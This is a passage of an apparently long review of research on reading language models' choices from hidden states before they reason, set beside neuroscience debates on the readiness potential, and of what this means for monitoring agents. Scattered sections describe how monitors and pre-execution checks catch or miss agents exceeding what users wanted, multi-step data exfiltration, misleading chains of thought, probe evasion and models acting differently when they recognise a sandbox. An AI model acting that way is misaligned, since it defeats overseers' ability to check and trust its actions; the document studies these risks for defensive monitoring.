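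Suppressing a tool call more often produced hesitation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote almost three times as much reasoning, including about whether it also needed the name of the state, and ended by asking the user for more details. In another case, the model wrote more than three times as much reasoning as usual, considering whether a weather tool accepted state names, and then made the same call as before.

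Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, obtained clearer results with a much smaller intervention. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which changing the verb changed the choice. They used Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, so the first output token showed whether the model would call a tool.

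They computed a vector from 300 of these pairs, using the same method as Esakkiraja and colleagues. They added it once, at its natural size (α = 1), to the last token of the prompt at one layer. In 200 held-out pairs, adding the vector to the "discuss" type of request always made the model begin a tool call, and subtracting it from the "write" type always prevented one.

The researchers then used the same vector in long customer-service conversations where the model had between 16 and 43 tools. It caused a tool call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text, and suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. For random vectors of the same length, the rates were 0.0% and 1.5%.

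The push was no larger than the average difference between the two kinds of request, so this is better evidence that the model itself uses the direction. But the lead time was only one token, as it was when Wu and colleagues switched one tool for another. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their readings before hundreds of tokens of reasoning, so those readings are more informative about early choices, even though their steering was cruder.

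### Answers read before the explanation

The same methods work on some choices that involve no tools. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models' developers had trained them to follow instructions, but not to reason at length before answering.

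Each model answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions. It had to spot anachronisms (such as a man using an iPhone during the fighting on Iwo Jima), judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible and whether an action was socially acceptable, and decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. In a typical logic question, the model read a description of the order of three books on a shelf and judged whether the statement "The black book is the leftmost" was plausible.

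The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the hidden state at the final colon. They computed the average state before a "yes" and before a "no", took the difference, and scored each new state by how closely it pointed in that direction. They used 500 examples of each task to find the direction and another 500 to test it. They also randomized whether "yes" was option A or B, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter.

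The table shows how well the early readings predicted the final answer. The last two columns give the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the models, with and without a chain of thought.

| Task | AUROC, all five models | AUROC, Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
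| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

Early prediction should be harder on the logic task if the model works out the answer while it writes. The results for Gemma 2 9B fit this expectation, since the more the reasoning improved its accuracy, the less predictable its answer was beforehand. This makes the high prediction scores on the other tasks more credible, because a flaw that inflated every score would probably have inflated the logic scores too.

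The pattern is less consistent across models. Reasoning did not help Gemma 2 2B with logic (its accuracy went from 62.4% to 62.2%), yet its logic answers were the hardest of any to predict. A model that often guesses may be hard to predict simply because its answers vary from run to run.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for an immediate answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the model changed at most 20% of its answers, so it usually did not need the written reasoning to reach them. When given misleading reasoning instead, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms. The early readings had been almost perfect on that task, so an answer can be readable from the start and still change.

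For the steering test, the researchers took cases the model had originally answered correctly and added the "yes" or "no" direction at every token after the prompt. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding random directions of equal length. The random directions also flipped many answers, at rates that tended to level off near 50%, as expected if a disrupted model picks between two options at random. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random directions disrupted less.

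Some of the steered reasoning resembled the "Baby Shark" case. To justify calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, one model wrote that he was a basketball player. Another correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest. In cases like the second, the written argument did not support the changed answer, so steering can change an answer without first changing the argument.

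Confused reasoning was more common than either. Cox and colleagues had another language model classify the steered responses, then rechecked 200 of them chosen at random. The model had originally classified 108 of those 200 as containing both a false statement and an illogical conclusion. Many of the changed answers therefore came with incoherent reasoning, which is weaker evidence that the answer was fixed in advance than a coherent defence of the wrong answer would be.

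Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have partly acted on the answer directly. They conclude that the direction is available before the reasoning and influences the answer, but they take no position on whether the steering changed a choice the model had already made.

Their one test of a model trained to reason at length gave weaker results. In GPT-OSS-20B, early readings exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering changed very few answers. The kind of choice seems to matter as well as the kind of model, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could read tool choices early in the same model.

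In *Why2Speak*, researchers tested a model with its reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning off, they could predict from the prompt's hidden state whether the model would intervene, with an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.621 for a text baseline. With reasoning on, the AUROC from the prompt's hidden state was only 0.664, against 0.631 for the text baseline, but it rose to 0.976 when the hidden state was read after the reasoning had finished. Both results are consistent with the view that choices are settled early if that view is limited to choices the model can make without working anything out.

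### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known example of early selection comes from poetry. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers wanted to know whether the model picked "rabbit" when it reached the end of the second line or earlier.

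The researchers broke the model's hidden states down into features, patterns of activity that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and change the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit."

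When the researchers added a "green" feature at the line break, the model ended the line with "green", even though it did not rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" produced the chosen ending 70% of the time. Suppressing the two rhyming words and adding "green" had an effect only at the line break, not at the other tokens the researchers tried. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

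In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) objected that this evidence covered only a few examples from one model that outsiders could not examine. They looked for the same behaviour in 23 downloadable models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", for instance, they subtracted the average hidden state for lines ending in "-ing" from the average for lines ending in "-ight", then added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden state of one token at the end of the first line.

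This worked in all the models, although less well in some of the weakest. Before steering, Gemma2 9B completed one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. To check this more widely, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It often chose the new rhyme, because the rest of the second line already led up to it.

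They found a similar effect in short answers to questions. When they steered a model from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart", it also became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun.

These experiments avoid a weakness of the tool-call and question-answering studies. The researchers changed the model's internal state at one token, made no further changes, and saw the effect several words later. An early state therefore had a lasting influence on what the model wrote.

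A probe can still predict a choice from a hidden state that the model does not use to make it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, on average about eight tokens ahead. The probes worked well in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models kept using the rhyming word in the first line rather than the information the probes had found at the line break.

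Ma and Rui also tried predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, but their probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. Early selection seems to depend on something that restricts the ending in advance, as a rhyme does. A decision about whether to call a tool may be restricted in the same way, since the prompt reduces it to two options before the model writes anything.

### What would follow for monitoring

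If an action is often readable before the reasoning begins, a monitor could flag it hundreds of tokens before the model acts, and the software could pause the run or ask a person to check it. Wu and colleagues tested a related warning for calls to the wrong tool. They averaged the hidden states for a few example requests per tool, and treated a new request as risky if it was about equally close to the averages for two tools. Across four models, this predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 and added less than a tenth of a millisecond. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the researchers ranked the calls by risk and did not set a threshold for an alarm.

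Supporters of this view also conclude that a monitor should not rely on the chain of thought alone. Esakkiraja and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may mislead readers about why a model acted, because their steered models often invented reasons for the imposed choice. That is a good reason to look at hidden states as well. But they counted invented reasons only in steered runs, so their results do not show how often a model invents reasons without steering.

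They also propose penalising models during training when a probe can predict the action too confidently before the reasoning begins. They hope the reasoning would then do more to determine the action. This has not yet been tried, and a model could respond by representing its choice in a form the probe no longer detects.

Much of the case for early warning depends on the steering experiments, which show that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the choice. They do not show that the choice was already final. Suppose that a model's state at the end of the prompt gives a tool call a 60% chance, and the reasoning then settles whether the model makes the call. A probe could still predict the call better than guessing, and pushing the state could still change the outcome in many runs. Similarly, a hint before a round of rock-paper-scissors can change a player's move even if the player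 has not yet chosen.

Steering also doesn't show whether a probe detects the coming action or only the kind of request that usually leads to it. Because Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model throughout its reasoning, they may have changed a choice it was still making. Steering it once before the reasoning, as in the rhyme experiments, would better test whether the early state has a lasting effect on tool calls. To show that the choice was final, researchers would also need evidence that later reasoning could not have reversed it.

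## The view that an early signal is not yet a decision

Predicting a choice from an early signal does not show that the choice is final. Neuroscientists faced this problem long before anyone trained a probe on a language model. Some concluded from early brain activity that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of deciding. Others replied that this activity may only make a movement more likely. In 2026, researchers raised a related objection to probes that predict a language model's answer partway through its reasoning. Such a probe may detect the word the model is about to write, which may not be its final answer.

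### Brain activity before the urge to move

Much of the dispute concerns Benjamin Libet's task, in which people moved whenever they liked and used a rotating dot to report when they had felt the urge to move. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene repeated the task with 16 people, who reported feeling the urge about 150 milliseconds before they pressed a button. The readiness potential can begin a second or more before a movement, well before the reported urge.

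But participants in this task choose only the exact moment to move. They agree at the outset that they will move, and there is only one movement to make. The review *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the conscious intention to move existed before the readiness potential began.

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) added a choice between two actions. People lay in an fMRI scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they chose the left or right button and pressed it at once. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made up their minds. In 88.6% of cases, they placed the decision in the last second before the press.

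The researchers could predict, better than chance, which button a participant would press seven seconds before the reported decision. They used activity in two brain regions, one at the very front and one further back in the parietal cortex. Blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons, so the signal may have begun up to ten seconds before the reported decision. The predictions were at most about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

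An accuracy of 60% doesn't show on its own whether a person has already chosen or is only leaning one way, because either could produce it. Suppose that seven seconds before the press, a person's brain is in a state that leads to the left button 60% of the time. A decoder that identified this state perfectly would be right 60% of the time, even though the choice was still open. A decoder could also be right 60% of the time if the choice was already fixed but the scanner picked it up only faintly.

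Soon and colleagues wrote that the brain activity "influenced" and "shaped" the coming decision, which could be true whether or not the early signal was already a decision. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, the researchers said they did not yet know where in the brain the final decision happens, or whether a person could still reverse a decision that the regions showing this early activity had prepared.

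### How random drift can look like preparation

Schurger and colleagues proposed that the readiness potential is mostly random drift, and that it looks like preparation because of how researchers average it. In their model, a level of brain activity x changes in small steps:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a constant push towards moving, which reflects the participant's knowledge that they have to move at some point. The leak k drains part of the current level x, ξ is a random number, c sets the size of the random part, and Δt is the length of a step. The movement starts when x reaches a threshold. Schurger and colleagues fixed c at 0.1 and set I to 0.11, k to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.298 to match how long their participants waited.

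Their simulation updated the level a thousand times per second, but one-second steps are enough to show the idea. In each step, half of the old level leaks away, the constant push adds 0.11, and a random push raises or lowers the level. The random pushes below are invented.

| Second | Left over from before | Constant push | Random push | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.11 | +0.05 | 0.16 |
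| 2 | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.11 | +0.08 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.1175 | 0.11 | +0.12 | 0.3475 |

The level passes 0.298 in the fourth second, and the person moves. If the fourth random push had been −0.05 instead, the level would have fallen to about 0.18 and the person would not have moved. The two runs are identical at the end of the third second, so even a perfect decoder could not have told at that point which would end in a movement.

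Without random pushes, the level would rise and level off at 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, below the threshold. The pushes typically move it about 0.1 above or below that value, so it eventually crosses the threshold.

Brain activity before a movement looks like preparation because researchers line the trials up on the movement and average backwards. This leaves out the moments when the activity drifted upwards and no movement followed. The same thing would happen with a river whose level rises and falls at random from day to day. The average level over the days before each flood would rise steadily, because the river rarely reaches flood level in a single day, but that average would leave out the days when the river rose just as far and then fell again.

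Schurger and colleagues chose the settings to fit the waiting times, then checked whether the same settings also reproduced the readiness potential. The simulated average closely matched the shape of the measured one (r² = 0.96) up to 150 milliseconds before the button press.

They also tested the prediction that, if activity drifts up and down all the time, people should react faster to an unexpected signal when the activity happens to be near the threshold. In 150 further trials per person, a click could sound at a random moment, and the participant then had to press the button as quickly as possible. Voltage over the half second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not predict it. The researchers also excluded the roughly 4% of trials in which people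 said they had been about to move anyway.

On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press and close to when people report the urge. Schurger and colleagues suggest using the word "decision" only for that crossing. They acknowledge that their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity.

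Schurger and colleagues modeled when a person moves, whereas Soon and colleagues predicted which button the person would press. Schurger and colleagues think their idea extends to such choices. For example, if someone is a little hungry and a little thirsty, a random fluctuation might determine whether they reach for a muffin or a cup of coffee.

The model also explains why devices that watch the brain continuously have had trouble predicting movements from slow voltage changes. If the activity often approaches the threshold and falls back, a device that responds to the approach will raise many false alarms. The live system built by Maoz and colleagues avoided this problem because a countdown set the time of each movement.

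### Objections to the drift model

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that researchers have overstated the role of random fluctuations. (Haynes also worked on the 2008 button experiment.) They consider the evidence for random drift indirect because it depends largely on fitting a model to averages over many trials. They say they do not want to bring the readiness potential back into the debate about free will.

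They also show that the constant push contributes more to the level than the noise does. In the example above, the pushes of 0.11 account for about 0.21 of the final 0.35. When Bogler and colleagues ran the original model 10,000 times, 52.7% of the runs crossed the threshold within five seconds, while the constant push was still raising the level. This doesn't fit the picture of a system that stays just below the threshold until random noise carries it across.

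Without the constant push, and with a lower threshold to compensate, the model still produced a curve shaped like the readiness potential, but its waiting times no longer matched those of real people. A good fit to the curve is therefore weak evidence for any particular mixture of push and noise. Bogler and colleagues add that a model with no randomness during the build-up can explain the data about as well.

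If they are right about that last point, an early signal could be more informative than Schurger and colleagues allow. Without randomness during the build-up, waiting times could vary only because of differences present when it begins, such as a stronger push on some trials. Someone who measured those differences could predict the moment of movement from the start, while the activity was still far from the threshold.

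In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) refined the drift model by replacing the independent random pushes with noise that is correlated over time, as noise in the brain is. In a later review, *What is the readiness potential?*, Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) argue that models of this kind should make researchers reconsider the point at which they say a decision to act has occurred.

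The most direct test adds trials that do not end in a movement. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed 15 people a slideshow of nature photographs. In half the trials, the person pressed a button to see the next picture. In the other half, the picture changed by itself after a similar delay. The average voltage began to build up about a second before a button press, but a classifier could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart only from about 100 milliseconds before the press.

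The researchers then repeated the analysis in the traditional way, comparing the moments before a press with an earlier part of the same trial. This made the movement seem predictable much earlier. Simulated noise with no early signal gave the same misleading result.

One of the study's reviewers objected that failing to find an early difference in 15 people does not show that none exists. The classifier did slightly better than chance at some earlier times, though not significantly, and it could have missed a fainter early signal even though it succeeded close to the press. A study of mice, *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, reports predicting actions several seconds ahead. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues reply that this study also compared only recordings that ended in a movement.

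*Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the meaning of the readiness potential as still contested. The recent human evidence makes it hard to treat the start of the readiness potential as the moment of decision, but it can't rule out an earlier commitment that scalp electrodes don't detect.

### Reading the next word instead of the answer

Most tool-call probes on language models avoid this averaging problem because researchers trained them both on runs that ended in a call and on runs that did not. But probes that look for an answer during the chain of thought may detect the next word instead of the model's decision. A model that weighs several options usually writes their names as it goes, and just before it writes a name, its hidden state has to contain the information needed to produce that name.

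In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this on DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which the model must work through rules to pick one of several candidates. The way a candidate appears in the puzzle doesn't reveal whether it is the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small downloadable model, solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning.

The researchers trained a probe to predict the model's final answer and tested it at several positions before and after the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer, which is about chance, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, its accuracy had fallen to 38.9%. A lasting record of a decision would probably not fade as soon as the model had written the answer.

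Han and colleagues separated the next word from the final answer by looking at places where the two differ. Suppose the answer to a puzzle is "Falcon", but the model first considers "Heron". The researchers trained two probes of the same design on the same hidden states, taken at the token just before "Heron", one to predict the next candidate the model would mention (Heron) and the other to predict the final answer (Falcon). They used only puzzles the model solved, and only places where it had not yet mentioned the right answer.

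The two probes need different baselines. With five candidates, random guessing would pick the final answer one time in five. In this test, the next candidate mentioned is always wrong, so a probe that learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed one time in four. Averaged over the real puzzles, the baselines were 0.186 for the final answer and 0.234 for the next mention.

Han and colleagues call the difference between the two results, after subtracting the baselines, the emission gap. For Qwen3.5-4B it is:

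(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

The probe that predicted the next mention was almost always right, while the probe that predicted the final answer did barely better than guessing. The table gives the main results, with baselines in brackets. The last row uses logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a public test set.

| Model and task | Cases | Next mention | Final answer | Emission gap |
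|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.51 |

The figures are medians of three training runs, so a reported gap can differ slightly from the difference between the two figures. The logic puzzles are weaker evidence because, in some of those cases, the right answer had already appeared in the model's output.

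A probe for the final answer might also fail because it is too weak. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial trace of the right answer to the hidden states. With the trace at full strength, the probe for Qwen3.5-4B identified the right answer 97.5% of the time. At a tenth of that strength, it was right 31.7% of the time, compared with 22.1% without the trace. The probe can therefore detect a fairly faint signal of that form, but the model might represent its final answer in another form that the probe would miss.

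This result has different implications for the tool-call studies. The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues had a lead time of one token, so the next word and the choice were the same thing. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their earliest readings long before the call, so the next word can't explain them.

### When the final answer is the stronger signal

Han and colleagues also found a contrary case when they gave Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. The probes could use all the hidden states up to a given point. The researchers set the experiment's rules before generating the data, although two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks and produced no results.

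They again trained one probe to predict the next option the model would mention (A, B, C or D) and another to predict its final answer, and compared them wherever the two differed. Over 467 questions, the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat its own by 63.

Several further checks suggest that this probe had found something real:

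- It beat its baseline by 40 points even before the model had mentioned any of the options.
- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's own wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. It was therefore following what the model would choose, not what the question called for.
- Simply repeating the last option mentioned would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

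The comparison favours the final answer because it stays the same throughout a question, while the next mention keeps changing. Han and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 40-point difference between the probes as a measure of how much the model stores about each. Even so, a probe that predicts the model's mistakes before the model has named any option is good evidence that information about the choice is present early.

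It is less clear why the order reversed. The model, the task, the type of probe and the places where the researchers applied it all changed between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried to find out why by testing two models on both tasks, but the probes for the next mention did not train properly on DecisionDepth. They stress that when a probe fails to train, researchers can't tell from that whether the information is there.

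One part of that attempt did produce a usable but exploratory result. On the MMLU questions, Qwen3.5-4B also showed a stronger signal for the final answer, by 36 points at the more reliable of the two layers tested. It had shown the opposite pattern on the puzzles, so explaining the reversal doesn't require a difference between models.

### Attempts to change the answer

Neither pattern shows whether the model uses what the probes detect. Han and colleagues tried to find out by steering Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate on DecisionDepth. They first tested the method at the point where the model writes its final answer, where steering should have had an obvious effect, but it changed none of 400 answers. Because the method failed this test, they drew no conclusion from it, and they do not treat the failure as evidence against the findings of Cox and colleagues, whose steering did change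 answers.

They then tried a cruder method, replacing the model's hidden state at one layer just before it mentioned one candidate with the state from just before it mentioned another. The model then named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, versus 8.6% when the replacement came from a random place in the same text. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement.

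The model could be made to mention a different candidate and still reach the same conclusion, as expected if the next mention and the decision are separate. But the full hidden state just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write that name, so the change in which candidate it mentioned is not surprising. The conclusion may have stayed the same only because the model recovered, since the rest of its reasoning was still available. Han and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory, and did not set in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no effect.

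### How far ahead the reasoning is visible

If a model had planned its whole argument at the start, its early hidden states should reveal more than the answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked in these states for the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. They expected the smaller model to show more planning because its reasoning was shorter and more decisive.

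In one task, Parity, the model sees a row of digits and must say whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times. A single extra digit can change the answer, so to answer early the model would have to count the whole row at once. The probe for Qwen3-32B scored 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.94 after it had counted the last. For the specially trained model, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.97 at the same point.

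Another task describes a set of one-way links between points and asks whether a path connects two of them. The probes could detect the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. On both tasks, the models did little better than guessing when they had to answer without reasoning. The probes probably found no early answer because the models had not yet worked one out.

On two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the probe's accuracy instead rose near the start of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a hidden chain of reasoning. On almost every task, the probe's early reading was right less often than the model's own answer, whether or not the model reasoned before answering.

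The other two measures also suggest short-range planning. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy generally fell for later tokens, except on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Early hidden states were poor predictors of the reasoning's length, except on tasks where a longer input simply means more steps. On those tasks, the probe could have picked up the length of the input.

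These results might help explain why Han and colleagues found opposite patterns. A model can form a likely answer to a knowledge question straight away, but if a puzzle requires several steps, there may be no answer for a probe to find until the model has done them. Similarly, Cox and colleagues found that answers to logic questions were the hardest for their early probes to predict. However, Xu and colleagues' probes could also have missed plans that the models store in a more complicated form.

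Xu and colleagues also used the early signal to cut reasoning short. They let the model write five tokens of reasoning, and if the probe was confident about the answer by then, they had the model answer directly. At the stricter of two settings, this cut short Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity questions. Its average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. A confident early reading therefore does identify some questions on which further reasoning hardly matters.

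### What this view accepts

People who hold this view can accept all of the early predictions. They dispute only that a probe's ability to predict the choice shows the model has already chosen. Han and colleagues say that even their strongest result, the clear early signal in Qwen3-8B, does not show when the model committed to its answer.

Information about a choice can exist before the choice is made. When the employee asks the model to delete the old backups, a probe at the end of the prompt might correctly give an 80% chance of deletion, and an operator might well want to know that. But the model would not yet have checked the folder, and if it found the only copy of something there, it might ask the employee before deleting anything.

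## The view that holding and inspecting the output is enough

Some people conclude that decoding a model's choice early solves a problem that AI systems do not have, because an operator can let the model finish a tool call and read it before it runs. The program that would run the call can hold it for half a second or an hour, or never run it. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can pause a person's hand between the decision and the movement, so a computer needs a signal from the brain to pick the winning move before the hand moves.

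### Holding a call until a check has finished

Suppose an employee asks an agent to email the quarterly sales figures to Dana in accounts. The model writes a `send_email` call that would send the figures to Dana and to an address at another company, which it found in an old message. The company's software holds the call for half a second while it checks that every recipient either works at the company or appears in the employee's request. The second address fails this check, so the software blocks the email and returns an error. The model can then drop the address or ask the employee about it.

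The live system that Maoz and colleagues built also made its predictions with at least half a second to spare, but they were right in only 68% of rounds. By contrast, the held call shows the exact recipients, because the email program will use the same text.

Anthropic uses a more flexible version of this check in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls that only read files go through unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder. A second language model judges the rest. It first gives a one-token verdict, for which it is instructed to err towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but none of the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a bad call.

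This process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which does not clearly permit overwriting the code's shared history. An earlier warning of what the agent would do would not have settled whether the user had agreed to it.

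People did much worse than an automatic check in a study that Anthropic commissioned and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, after researchers had replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code, but Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of requests. How much holding a call helps therefore depends on how good the check that follows is.

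Anthropic has since added something close to the recipient rule. Before the agent uploads code, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another.

### Running a copy ahead

Some harm takes several tool calls. An agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder, compress it and upload it, and the first two steps would look harmless if each call were checked separately. An operator can instead run a copy of the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with stand-in files and a fake email server, and see what the whole sequence does.

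Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used a simple form of this to label their data in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and had it answer, which showed directly what it would have answered if it had stopped there.

If the software draws tokens at random, one copy may not do what the original will do. If a model uploads the customer list in 5% of runs, 20 copies would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of showing at least one upload, and reaching 95% would take about 60 copies. The operator can instead approve one copy's recorded calls and run exactly those, but this works only if the real tools return what the stand-ins did. A colleague may reply to the real email, or a web page may have changed. The model might also behave differently if it recognised the sandbox.

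Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Letting a system run ahead in a sandbox suits a long task with predictable tools better than a conversation with other people.

### Output confidence compared with probes

A finished output also comes with the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. If those probabilities reveal mistakes as well as a probe does, an operator who can wait for the output has less reason to read hidden states.

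Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared the two methods on 500 trivia questions. They measured a model's confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its answer and adjusting for length. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and a common adjustment is to take the cube root, which gives 0.71. They also trained probes on hidden states from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. The table shows how well each method separated wrong answers from right ones.

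| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence outperformed the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though each probe's score comes from its best position and layer, which favours the probe. The largest gap is 0.157 according to the abstract, but 0.101 according to the figures in the table.

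Roy and colleagues conclude that the one advantage of probes is that they work before the model has produced any output. This could matter if a medical system has to block an answer before anyone sees its first word, or look something up before it starts to answer. But in a separate analysis by position, the probes' AUROC just before the answer was only 0.60 to 0.66 in those five models. Steering along the probe's direction, at one token and one layer, corrected no wrong answers in any model, so an early flag would have to trigger some other remedy.

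An operator can use both methods. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much hidden states add when a detector already has all the output-side information, including the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. It tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when the models had to recall the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique, and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. There was little left to gain on the recall task, because the catalogue number alone gave one model's detector an AUROC of 0.98.

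Other comparisons favour hidden states. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) used a detector more elaborate than a linear probe, which beat methods based on output confidence on Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model checked its work. Neither method is better in every comparison, and hidden states added little where researchers built a strong baseline from the model's output.

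These studies all concern mistakes, but a model can also be entirely confident about a harmful action. If a user tells an agent to send the customer list to a competitor, the model may give the competitor's address a probability close to 1. Output confidence might help catch a mistyped address, but it can't replace the recipient rule.

Hidden states can also help with text that is already finished. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gave completed answers to a second language model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 at detecting claims that the source documents did not support, compared with 0.66 for an existing checker that gave its verdict as a score. An operator could use such a probe on an output without access to the internals of the model that wrote it.

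### When the text looks harmless

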